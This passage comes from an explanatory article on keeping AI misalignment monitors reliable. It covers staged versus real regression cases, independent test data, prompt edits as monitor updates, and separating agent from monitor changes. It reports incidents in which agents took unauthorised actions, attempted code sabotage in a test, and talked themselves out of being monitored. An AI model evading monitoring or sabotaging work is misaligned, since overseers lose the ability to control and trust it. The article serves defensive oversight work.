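The 78% leaves out harmful conversations that both detectors missed, so it isn't true recall. Still, the method has revealed large-scale misuse that other methods had missed, and Anthropic has used it to improve its other classifiers. When one detector helps to correct another, a person should check a sample of the labels, because the second may otherwise learn the first one's errors.

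### Filling the regression set with staged cases

Because there are so few real cases, most of the regression set has to be staged or synthetic. OpenAI's *How we detect frontier model misalignment* (October 2026) lists tests on recorded incidents and simulated attacks, alongside audits of current traffic.

New incidents also supply new tests. During a limited internal release, one of OpenAI's models behaved in ways that earlier tests had missed, according to the trade news site IT Brief New Zealand. OpenAI halted access, built evaluations from the incidents and rebuilt parts of its monitoring before restoring restricted access. Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026) describes four kinds of unintended action with minimal real-world impact. Mild incidents like these would be useful regression cases because they are real examples of how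 an agent goes wrong, not invented ones.

Staged cases are often too easy. OpenAI's monitor got a perfect score on a test in which an agent tried to sabotage code, but OpenAI noted that the test was easier than real use in several respects. A team should report results on staged and real cases separately, and shouldn't present recall on staged cases as recall on real ones.

The test cases also have to be independent of the data used to train and tune the monitor. Cunningham and colleagues compared several of their classifiers on about 7,000 exchanges from testers whose work had never entered the training data, so a classifier couldn't score well by recognising the style of someone it had seen in training. They then used the same exchanges to choose each classifier's weight in a combination, which makes the combined result slightly optimistic. The effect is probably small for the probe and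 its partner, since equal weights did nearly as well.

### A new prompt is an update

When the monitor is a language model following written instructions, called a prompt, someone can change it by editing a sentence. The edit requires no retraining, so it may not look like a new version, but it can affect the score of every session.

After two incidents involving its internal agents, OpenAI gave its automatic reviewer specific instructions about keeping monitoring in place, as Zorz (2026) reports in *OpenAI’s coding agents talked themselves out of being monitored*. An instruction to look harder for one problem might make the model less attentive to another, so a team should compare the old and new prompts on the same saved sessions for every such edit. This recommendation is an inference, not a documented practice. Since a language model can give different answers to the same input, the team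 should also run the old prompt twice to see how many verdicts change by chance.

Replacing the model behind the prompt is also an update, even if the prompt stays the same. With self-assessment, this happens at every release, because the model that holds the conversation also judges it. Zhang and colleagues expect the assessments to improve as the models do, but a better average can still hide negative flips. Anthropic's probe depends even more closely on the model it guards, because it reads that model's internal numbers, so a new model would almost certainly need a newly trained probe.

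Neither OpenAI nor Anthropic seems to have published how many cases a new monitor missed that its predecessor had caught, or how often their reviewers are wrong. Outsiders therefore can't tell whether corrections to these monitors have caused forgetting.

### When the watched model changes

A new agent can also change what counts as normal. The OpenAI model whose behaviour earlier tests missed could work for long periods on open-ended problems, including mathematical research, which gave it more opportunities to take unauthorised actions. A monitor tuned on short sessions might flag long ones just because they are unusual, or miss one bad step among thousands of good ones.

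If the company replaces the agent and the monitor in the same week, it can't tell which of them caused a jump in alerts. Saved sessions can separate the two effects. Suppose alerts rise from 7 to 20 a day, and the team runs both monitors on a day's sessions from each agent:

| | Old agent's sessions | New agent's sessions |
|---|---|---|
| Old monitor | 7 alerts | 18 alerts |
| New monitor | 8 alerts | 20 alerts |

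In this invented example, most of the increase comes from the agent. Reviewers still have to decide whether the extra alerts reflect worse conduct or just unfamiliar work.

The comparison requires a monitor that can score both agents' sessions. A probe trained on the old model's internal activations generally can't score the new model's sessions, so a company that relies on probes should also keep an older monitor that reads only the session text. Its model and prompt should stay frozen so that it can serve as a reference.
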